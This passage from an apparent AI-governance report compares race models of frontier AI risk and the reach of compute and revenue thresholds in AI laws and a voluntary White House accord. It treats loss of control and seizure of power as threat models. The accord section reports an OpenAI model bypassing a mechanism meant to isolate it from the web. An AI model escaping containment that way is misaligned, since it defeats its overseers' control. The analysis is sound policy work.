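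A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the team's enmity towards the others. At $e=1$, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, gives two reasons why enmity might be lower: being first may bring little advantage, or a disaster may threaten an economy that all the firms depend on.

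Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts $s$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at $s=\mu/(en)$, so the probability of disaster is

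$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}\quad\text{if }\mu<en,$$

and zero otherwise. With $\mu=e=1$, it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. In a larger field each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI, while it gains as much as before from cutting corners.

The effect of adding teams can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two cases. In the first, capability matters little and enmity is at its maximum. In the second, capability matters much more than precautions and enmity is moderate.

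| What teams know | 2 teams, $\mu=1$, $e=1$ | 5 teams, $\mu=1$, $e=1$ | 2 teams, $\mu=5$, $e=0.5$ | 5 teams, $\mu=5$, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

When teams know only their own capability, only the weaker ones need to cut corners on safety. A weak team could beat one rival by luck, but it is much less likely to beat four, so adding teams makes a careless winner less likely. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners to stay ahead of the runner-up. The runner-up tends to be closer in a larger field, so adding teams tends to make the leader cut more corners.

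Real labs are between these two cases. They can see one another's benchmark scores, which makes extra competitors more dangerous, but they can't see one another's unreleased models.

The model includes only teams that could finish first, so a developer with no chance of winning doesn't affect the risk, however careless it is. Adding a team doesn't reduce the capability of the existing ones, because the new team brings its own.

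### Dividing a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about resources, that firms share a fixed pool. Each firm divides its part between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to be first to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people). Putting more into safety makes doom less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the pool, each one devotes a larger fraction of its resources to speed. The industry then moves faster, and doom becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

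This model suits a concentration index for compute unusually well. Splitting the same chips among ten equal firms instead of five halves the HHI from 2,000 to 1,000 and, in the model, raises the risk. A regulator could read a falling index as a warning if the total stock of chips hadn't changed.

But the total stock does change, and the effect of extra resources depends on how many firms there are. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it until the number of firms passes a critical level. The expected value then becomes negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

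Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more likely when the number is above it. A cap on compute could therefore make doom more likely in an industry with few firms.

Combining these results shows what happens when a newcomer brings its own chips. Suppose the existing firms first give the newcomer an equal share of the old pool, which raises the risk, and all the firms then receive enough chips to restore the old amount per firm. Above the critical number, the extra chips raise the risk further, so the newcomer increases the risk overall. Below it, the extra chips lower the risk, so the newcomer could increase or reduce the risk overall.

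The newcomer's aims matter too. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could improve outcomes in the model, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more cautious. In that case, risk would fall even though the number of developers had risen.

### Two, three and four labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between labs that each have their own compute. The race covers a takeoff period, which starts when a model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5 percent of its compute for safety, chooses what share to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. Safety knowledge accumulates every month, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its models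 when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level.

The catastrophe in this model is mainly a loss of control, and it wipes out every lab's stake whichever lab causes it. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard $H$, which gives a probability of catastrophe of $1-e^{-H}$. The value of a month, $V$, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers $H$. In the main scenario $V$ is smaller at slower speeds. Labs therefore hold back until $V$ has fallen to a certain hurdle, where

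$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $N$ is the number of labs.
- $r$ is the monthly discount rate, or how much a lab loses by waiting a month for its payoff.
- $\kappa$ is how strongly speed affects who wins the commercial prize. If one lab finishes a month before another, it is $e^{\kappa}$ times as likely to win.
- $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything at stake. If the prize is worth $\Pi$ and each surviving lab is worth $B$ without it, then $\pi=\Pi/(\Pi+NB)$.

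If one lab speeds up enough to finish a month earlier, it gains $r$ from the earlier payoff and $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ from its better odds of winning. It also loses $V/N$ from the hazard its own models add, because Gan assumes that each lab contributes only one $N$th of the industry's hazard. Setting the loss equal to the total gain and multiplying by $N$ gives the condition.

With three labs, Gan sets $r$ at 0.25 percent a month, $\kappa$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at one half. The hurdle is 0.75 percent from discounting plus 7.5 percent from the contest, or about 8.3 percent a month. At the speed this hurdle implies, one more month of delay would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent, but no lab would accept it. If a common rule set one speed for all the labs, no lab could gain on the others by going faster, and the hurdle would be just $r$.

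| Arrangement | Hurdle (percent a month) | Compute spent on research (percent) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

Four labs hit a ceiling, since 95 percent is all the compute that remains after safety work. A fifth lab therefore changes nothing.

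These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates. The row for three labs is mostly an input, and only the other rows are results. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose $\kappa$ to make three labs spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The numbers are also very sensitive to $\kappa$, which nobody has measured. If speed mattered half as much to who wins, three labs would face a 49 percent probability of catastrophe, and if it mattered twice as much, they would face 81 percent. Getting $\kappa$ wrong by a factor of two therefore matters about as much as the difference between two labs and four.

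It is also unclear which row describes the real industry. In late 2026, between two and four developers were close to the leader, depending on the index and the lag allowed. In Gan's contest, a lab a year behind a rival still has about 40 percent of the rival's odds of winning. A ranking that drops developers more than three months behind the leader would therefore leave out labs that are serious competitors in this contest.

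### When each lab is a separate danger

The main version of Gan's model keeps the industry's total hazard fixed at any given speed, so adding a fourth lab doesn't increase the danger if every lab keeps the same pace. The rise from 53 to 81 percent therefore comes entirely from labs choosing to go faster. This assumption isolates the effect of competition on behaviour, but it is an odd way to treat accidents, because a fourth lab has its own engineers and bugs.

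Gan also considers a version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the original industry total. The condition becomes

$$V = 3r + 3\kappa\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB}.$$

The hurdle no longer rises steadily with $N$. Here are both versions with the same inputs. The ranges in the last column use Gan's sensitivity checks, in which labs with a hurdle of 6.8 to 8.3 percent spend 25 to 50 percent of their compute on research.

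| Labs | Hurdle, industry hazard fixed | Hurdle, hazard per lab fixed | Catastrophe, industry hazard fixed | Catastrophe, hazard per lab fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 53% | 51–60% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% | 81% | 76–84% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 81% | 83–90% |

If the hazard per lab is fixed, five labs race no harder than two, but something can go wrong in two and a half times as many places. The misuse formula $1-(1-p)^n$ also applies here, with $p$ as the chance that something goes wrong at each lab and $n$ as the number of labs. Three labs with a 37 percent chance each give a total of 75 percent, and a fourth lab moving at the same speed would raise it to 84 percent.

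Risk rises with the number of labs in both versions. In one, extra labs are dangerous because they make everyone hurry, so a speed limit removes most of the problem. In the other, each lab has a fixed chance of causing its own accident, so a speed limit helps, but every additional lab still adds risk. This second version seems more realistic for loss of control, unless the labs share so much code and training data that they would fail in the same way.

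### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

A slightly different assumption about accidents reverses the result. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that a catastrophe happens if any developer goes past some unknown limit, so the risk depends only on the most reckless one. Each of $N$ developers chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. Looser restraints make the technology more dangerous, but also stronger in the competition that follows if everyone survives.

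All the developers end up equally loose, because anyone with tighter restraints than the most reckless one could loosen them and gain ground without adding to the danger. The developer that most wants to win determines how loose they can all be. If the danger rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium short of maximum recklessness is

$$\left[1+\frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1+v/N}{\alpha v}\right]^{-1},$$

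where $v$ is the value of winning to the keenest developer, compared with a loss of 1 in a catastrophe, and $\alpha$ is how decisive a technological advantage is. The table uses Polborn's example of $v=0.1$, in which a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

| Developers | Catastrophe, $\alpha=3$ | Catastrophe, $\alpha=30$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
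| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A single developer would be safer than any number of competing ones, but two competitors are the worst case, as long as the one most eager to win values winning no more than it fears catastrophe. A small advantage often decides a contest between two developers but seldom one among ten, so a developer in a larger field has less to gain by taking the risk. The main harm it faces from a catastrophe is just as great, because a developer that is wiped out loses everything regardless of how many others are wiped out too.

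Polborn and Gan disagree less than they appear to. In both models, a lab's private gain from moving slightly ahead is proportional to

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB},$$

with $\Pi/B$ playing the part of Polborn's $v$. The difference is in how much of the added danger a lab takes into account. In Gan's main version each lab contributes one $N$th of the hazard, so its own carelessness costs it less as the field grows. In Polborn's model a developer that moves ahead of the rest raises the danger by the full amount, whatever $N$ is. Only the gain then depends on $N$, and it never rises beyond two developers if $\Pi$ is no larger than $B$.

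At the other extreme, labs may ignore the danger altogether. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff but cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. This seems too bleak as a general account, because a lab that can make its own models safer by waiting has some reason to wait. But it may fit a lab that expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous model the next day.

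Polborn also finds that maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium, however many developers there are, because a developer that holds back alone falls behind without making anyone safer. The table assumes that the developers reach the best equilibrium, which may be harder with ten than with two.

### Counting releases

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) counts deployed products. In its model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. A firm that releases before its rival gets a larger share of the market, but its product may turn out to be unsafe, in which case the firm can withdraw it.

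Competition can make both firms release earlier than would maximise their joint profit. This is more likely if their technologies are similar, since a safe product then probably faces a safe rival and gains more from a head start. But competition can also make firms release too late if their technologies are similar and testing is unreliable, because each firm would rather wait and see what happens to the other's customers.

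Choi and colleagues model only two firms, so their results don't show what effect a third would have. They do show that competition can delay a release, but this finding depends on firms being able to withdraw a dangerous product. A lab can't do that after publishing an AI model's weights or losing control of the model.

### One shared frontier

In Gan's model, the race disappears if every lab publishes its capability findings at once. The labs then share a frontier, so none can compete for the prize by getting ahead. Each lab's research also advances every lab's models, so each lab faces all of the danger it adds. The condition becomes $V=r$, as under a common rule, and no longer depends on $N$. In the three-lab scenario, research falls to 0.06 percent of compute. If only the contest for the prize is removed and the labs keep separate frontiers, research is 0.33 percent of compute and the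 probability of catastrophe is 12 percent.

A count of developers would miss this change completely. There are still three labs, but only one frontier.

Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal. Gan points out that they come with a delay, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use whatever labs publish. With $\kappa$ at 0.075, even a three-month delay would give the publishing lab odds of 1.25 to 1 against a rival. Publishing everything would also put dangerous capabilities within reach of many more people, and the model doesn't count the resulting misuse because it covers only accidents during development.

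### When one lab slows down alone

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, the level a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. The same restriction on all three labs would lower it to 6 percent, so one lab acting alone achieves 27 percent of that reduction. The share is similar for a milder restriction. A lab that cuts research to 10 percent achieves 30 percent of the reduction that a common rule at that level would.

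Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab's own models. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the probability would have fallen to about 61 percent, so their response accounts for the last four percentage points of the drop.

That response depends on the number of labs. When one lab slows down a little, the others also slow down if $\Pi/B$ is greater than $N(N-2)$, and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs it is 3, which is the ratio in Gan's scenario, so rivals don't react to a small change. With four labs it is 8, so at the same ratio rivals would speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, because in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down as well.

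The other accident rules give different answers. If the risk depends only on the most reckless developer, one lab's restraint doesn't reduce it unless others follow. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a lab's caution has no direct effect if the lab would have lost anyway. The 27 percent therefore applies only to labs that each contribute a share of the danger, and it shouldn't be quoted as a general value for acting alone.

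Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also has a modest effect in Gan's scenario. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the labs would raise the share they spend on research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies the separate problem of whether labs would keep to a limit on speed, in the case of two firms.

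### People in a simulated race

All these results assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave by recruiting 338 participants online to play in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved a player forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved a player forward one and a half.

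Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round. Against a Safe opponent it earned 2.4 rather than 1, and against an Unsafe opponent it earned 2 rather than 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100, or the two split it if they were tied.

At the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, while a loser faced no setback. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine would have had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

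The experiment supported neither of its two preregistered hypotheses. Unsafe play was no less common at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

The findings about rivalry come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The clearest finding is that people copied their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

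The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate is barely statistically significant ($p=0.048$), and it is not significant ($p=0.113$) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further behind was associated with slightly lower odds of choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as causal.

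This experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it doesn't test whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because each player faced only one rival. One player's setback also didn't hurt the other, whereas a loss of control over AI would hurt everyone.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, did vary the number of players, using language models in place of people. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily as the race grew from three to five players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game or miscalculated the payoffs. The results, which Pham and colleagues call exploratory, are very weak evidence of how companies run by people would behave.

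### Results that depend on the count

| Model | Who counts | Whose conduct sets the risk | Effect of going beyond two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams that could finish first | The winner's | Usually more risk, but less if capabilities are private and matter far more than precautions |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms sharing a fixed pool | Firms that favour speed over safety | More risk |
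| Gan, industry hazard fixed | Labs with their own compute | All labs', averaged | More risk, up to a ceiling |
| Gan, hazard per lab fixed | Labs with their own compute | All labs', added up | More risk in the cases Gan calculates |
| Polborn | Competing developers | The most reckless one's | Less risk if winning matters less than surviving |

Merging the seven developers near the frontier in April 2026 into two national projects, one American and one Chinese, would reduce $N$ from seven to two. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 81 to 53 percent. With Polborn's formula and $\alpha=30$, it would rise from 27 to 42 percent. Neither calculation accounts for the larger stock of chips each project would have, and all four percentages rest on invented inputs. But whether the merger raises or lowers the risk depends on whether accidents add up across labs or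 come from the most reckless one, and better inputs wouldn't settle that.

The effect of going from one developer to two depends less on the unit. In all the models in the table, except in the case where firms hold back to learn from each other's releases, a single developer, or a group bound by one rule, has less reason to take risks than two rivals do. This conclusion applies only to accidents. None of these models includes the danger that the sole developer uses its position to seize power, which is the main reason to want a second one.

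A smaller advantage from being first also lowers the risk in models with two, three and five developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 80 to 60 percent when $\mu=1$. In Polborn's example with two developers, making a technological advantage a tenth as decisive cuts the risk from 42 to 7 percent. In Gan's scenario, halving $\kappa$ improves safety slightly more than removing one of the three labs.

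## Whom laws and agreements cover

Existing frontier AI laws mostly determine which developers they cover by the compute used to develop a model, the company's revenue, or both. Coverage is the share of some quantity, such as compute or users, held by the developers a law or agreement binds, so the same rule can have high coverage on one measure and low coverage on another.

### What the laws measure

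The EU AI Act places extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents, on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." Article 51 presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though the provider can argue for an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five cover the model's parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and capabilities. The other two measure its reach by the number of registered end users and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

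California's SB 53, passed in 2025, regulates developers in two tiers. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a frontier developer, and must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new frontier model. A frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework if it and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. DeepMind's revenue therefore counts together with Google's, but Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic doesn't make Google and Anthropic affiliates.

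New York's RAISE Act covers almost the same developers as California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The amended law instead uses California's tests of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, finds that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

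A lab that spent $300 million on training and sold nothing would have met New York's original spending test, but it doesn't meet the revenue test that replaced it.

### How many developers each law catches

Under the assumptions used earlier for Grok 4 (100 days of training at 30 percent of rated speed), a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 2,000 H100-equivalents and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> takes about 20,000. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the smaller run would cost about $12 million, which many companies can afford, and the larger would cost about $117 million.

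| Law | Main test | Developers caught (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10–20 |
| SB 53, full duties | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | 5–10 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same | 5–10 |

The lower figure of five is the number of developers in Epoch AI's table of compute users. Each has enough revenue and could do a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with less than 4 percent of the chips it was using at the end of 2025. The upper figure of ten allows for companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alibaba, which have the money but don't generally publish their training compute. The European range adds smaller developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral, some of which may fall below the threshold.

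METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies for managing severe risks. The list has no Chinese developers and includes some small companies, such as Magic, that may never have trained a model above either threshold. It therefore supports a count of around a dozen, but doesn't show which developers the European test would cover.

### Strong models below the line

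GPT-5 outscores Grok 4, but by Epoch AI's speculative estimates it took only about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which puts it above the European line and below the American one. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, is below both. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. With the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, this gives

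$$6 \times (3.7\times10^{10}) \times (1.48\times10^{13}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}.$$

As algorithms improve, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given capability in image classification halves every nine months. If the same rate holds for frontier models, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today will take 10<sup>25</sup> in two and a half years. Legislators could lower the threshold to keep up, but the law would then cover more developers whose models are harmless.

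Legislators must also decide which operations to count. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lab can't avoid the threshold by shifting effort to those stages, as it could with a limit on pretraining loss. SB 53 counts in a similar way. The rule is less clear when a company adapts someone else's model. If the original training run counts towards the company's total, a startup that spends $10,000 adapting a very large open-weight model could become a frontier developer. If only the startup's own compute counts, it could make that model much more dangerous and stay far below the threshold.

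Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They advise policymakers to start with the outcome they want, and to plan for replacing the metric as well as updating the number. This is sound advice, and a reason not to use one compute threshold for every danger. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to find labs that might lose control of a very large model, but a poor way to find everyone who might help build a biological weapon.

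### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the main trigger for frontier regulation should be a characteristic of the company, such as annual spending on AI research and development, perhaps with a threshold of around $1 billion. Much of the danger depends on how a company works across many models, including how it runs experiments, guards its weights and uses unreleased systems to do research. A test based on a single training run can miss all of this. A company's total spending is also harder to reduce than the compute used in one run, and a high threshold exempts most startups.

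Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and GPT-5 was probably below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A lab could build an unusually capable system from several models that are each below it, but it would still have to pay for the staff and chips.

The most serious objection to a company spending threshold is that a small company can make something dangerous. A tool for designing proteins may need a thousandth of the compute of a large language model, and its maker might spend $20 million a year. Raising the threshold to protect startups would leave out more companies like this. The threshold can also cover companies it shouldn't, since a carmaker could spend $1 billion a year on driver assistance without training a general-purpose model.

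Companies might also try to stay under the threshold by splitting up. A lab with $1.2 billion of research spending could become three companies with $400 million each. Counting affiliates together, as California does for revenue, would catch this if the three companies were still affiliates, but not if they were independent and shared a training run under contract.

Whether a law or agreement should cover companies or models depends on the risk pathway. For loss of control or a seizure of power, covering the company is usually better, because its staff could lose control of a model or exploit it before anyone else had access. For misuse, the law needs to cover the dangerous model, whoever made it. SB 53 already combines the two approaches, using a model to identify the developer and revenue to decide how much the developer must do.

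Revenue tests may protect small companies less than they appear to. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, notes that startups dispute whether a $500 million exemption frees them from the cost of compliance. Contracts could pass that cost on to them if a large developer required its suppliers to provide the same records that the law requires from it.

### The White House Accord

Voluntary agreements cover those who sign them. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). Five of the companies are known mainly as developers or owners of frontier labs (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly designs chips. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's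 central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

The text calls for four layers of control in each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
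- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

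*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the leading labs already had internal guardrails before they signed, and that these sometimes failed, as when an OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. All six signatories, counting Google DeepMind as Google, are also among METR's twelve developers with published safety policies. The agreement therefore covers companies that had already made some commitments, but not the other six on METR's list, which include Amazon and Microsoft.

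The Accord legally binds nobody, so its legal coverage is zero. The table shows what its coverage would be if every signatory kept its commitments.

| Measure | Signatories' share (percent) |
|---|---|
| Compute in use at the end of 2025, if 16 million H100-equivalents were running | about 38 |
| Running compute by owner, with the same total | about 36 |
| AI chips shipped by five designers, late 2025 | 87 |
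| Developers within three months of the leader, April 2026 | 100 (4 of 4) |
| Developers within nine months of the leader, April 2026 | 57 (4 of 7) |
| Frontier models released in 2025 | at most 41 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter | at most 33 |
| Suppliers designated as critical to UK finance | 11 (1 of 9) |

The 38 percent is the combined use of all five developers in Epoch AI's table. The owners' figure combines the running chips of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, assuming that SpaceXAI owned all the chips it used. The figures for releases and OpenRouter are the shares of all American developers. They are upper limits on the signatories' shares because every signatory is American and some American developers didn't sign.

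The most impressive of the partial figures, 87 percent of chips shipped, is the least informative. Nvidia and Google design most of the world's AI chips, but the Accord concerns the models that a company trains and deploys, and Nvidia promised nothing about what its customers do with the chips. Amazon isn't a signatory, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, met Trump with the other executives and the company owns a large part of the compute that Anthropic rents.

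For loss of control, the 100 percent coverage of developers closest to the leader is fairly encouraging, particularly because the controls are meant to apply during training as well as after release. It is much less reassuring about misuse, because no Chinese developer signed and Moonshot remained free to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five weeks later. Anyone who downloads that model is also outside the Accord. Such an agreement can also do little about dependence in banking, as the low coverage of critical suppliers shows, because most of the important companies there don't develop frontier models.

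The Accord also leaves the labs free to race. Gan applies the three-lab model to it and finds that the labs have as much reason as before to speed up. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe in that scenario would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by putting more compute into capability research, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. These numbers depend on the model's invented inputs, and the model doesn't measure how well audits work. The point about incentives still seems right, since nothing in the Accord penalises a company for going faster.

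A small group of large companies may also write standards that suit its own members. Gan notes that the group's regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns, because competitors would be agreeing on how to run part of their business. Smaller developers have already objected to being left out. An August 2026 meeting at the White House produced another voluntary framework for frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The government kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller labs.

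### Whom Amodei's proposal would bind

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole frontier. The speed limit might require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

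The nearest guide to whom such a law would bind is the framework that Anthropic published in June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A developer would have to meet both of these conditions:

1. It has trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
2. It earns more than $500 million from AI, or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* also combined measures of compute and money, and added computing cost and performance on evaluations. The June version is simpler. It would cover a lab with no sales if the lab spent enough, because spending can substitute for revenue. It also counts only revenue from AI, so a company wouldn't qualify because of its sales in other businesses.

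These conditions would probably bind about eight American companies: the six signatories of the Accord, plus Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft matter more for the compute they own than for the capability of their models. Together with Google and Meta, they make up four of the five largest owners of compute. But the law would bind these companies as developers, so Amazon wouldn't have to check what its cloud customers were training unless the law also regulated cloud providers.

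The larger difference from the Accord is enforcement. Anthropic proposes penalties tied to worldwide revenue and wants the government to be able to block dangerous deployments. Two agreements with nearly the same members can have very different effects, so a coverage figure is incomplete without the duties and penalties involved.

Neither measure reaches far into China. Alibaba probably meets both of Anthropic's conditions, and Moonshot might, but an American regulator could act only against their business in the United States. It couldn't withdraw weights that people had already downloaded. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits are valuable despite Chinese competition, and recommends moving to international ones as early as possible.

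A leaked draft of Anthropic's bill drew opposing criticisms in October. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

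Sacks is right that 10<sup>25</sup> operations no longer marks the frontier. Grok 4 used about fifty times as much, and a run that costs $12 million now would cost $6 million in two years if chips' price performance continued to double every two years. But a threshold at that level would cover most startups only if compute were the only test. Under the June framework, a startup would also need $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The objection is stronger for a successful software company that adapts a large open-weight model, because it could meet the revenue condition and have the original run's compute counted toward its total.

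Congress may soon have to settle these definitions. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they could push a bill through even if the White House is unreceptive.

### Who slips through and who gets caught

Every test makes errors in both directions. The cases below are hypothetical except for Moonshot and Nvidia.

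| Test | A dangerous actor it would miss | A harmless actor it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute | The maker of a small, specialised tool for designing viruses | A company with a chatbot just above the line and years behind the leaders |
| EU AI Act, reach | A lab that uses its best model only internally | The maker of a popular writing assistant with modest abilities |
| SB 53, full duties | A lab with a model above the line and no revenue | A retailer that adapts a huge open-weight model, if the original run counts |
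| RAISE Act, as amended | A group that steals a finished model | A bank that trains a very large model to handle its own paperwork |
| Company research spending | A small firm with a cheap but dangerous model | A carmaker working on driver assistance |
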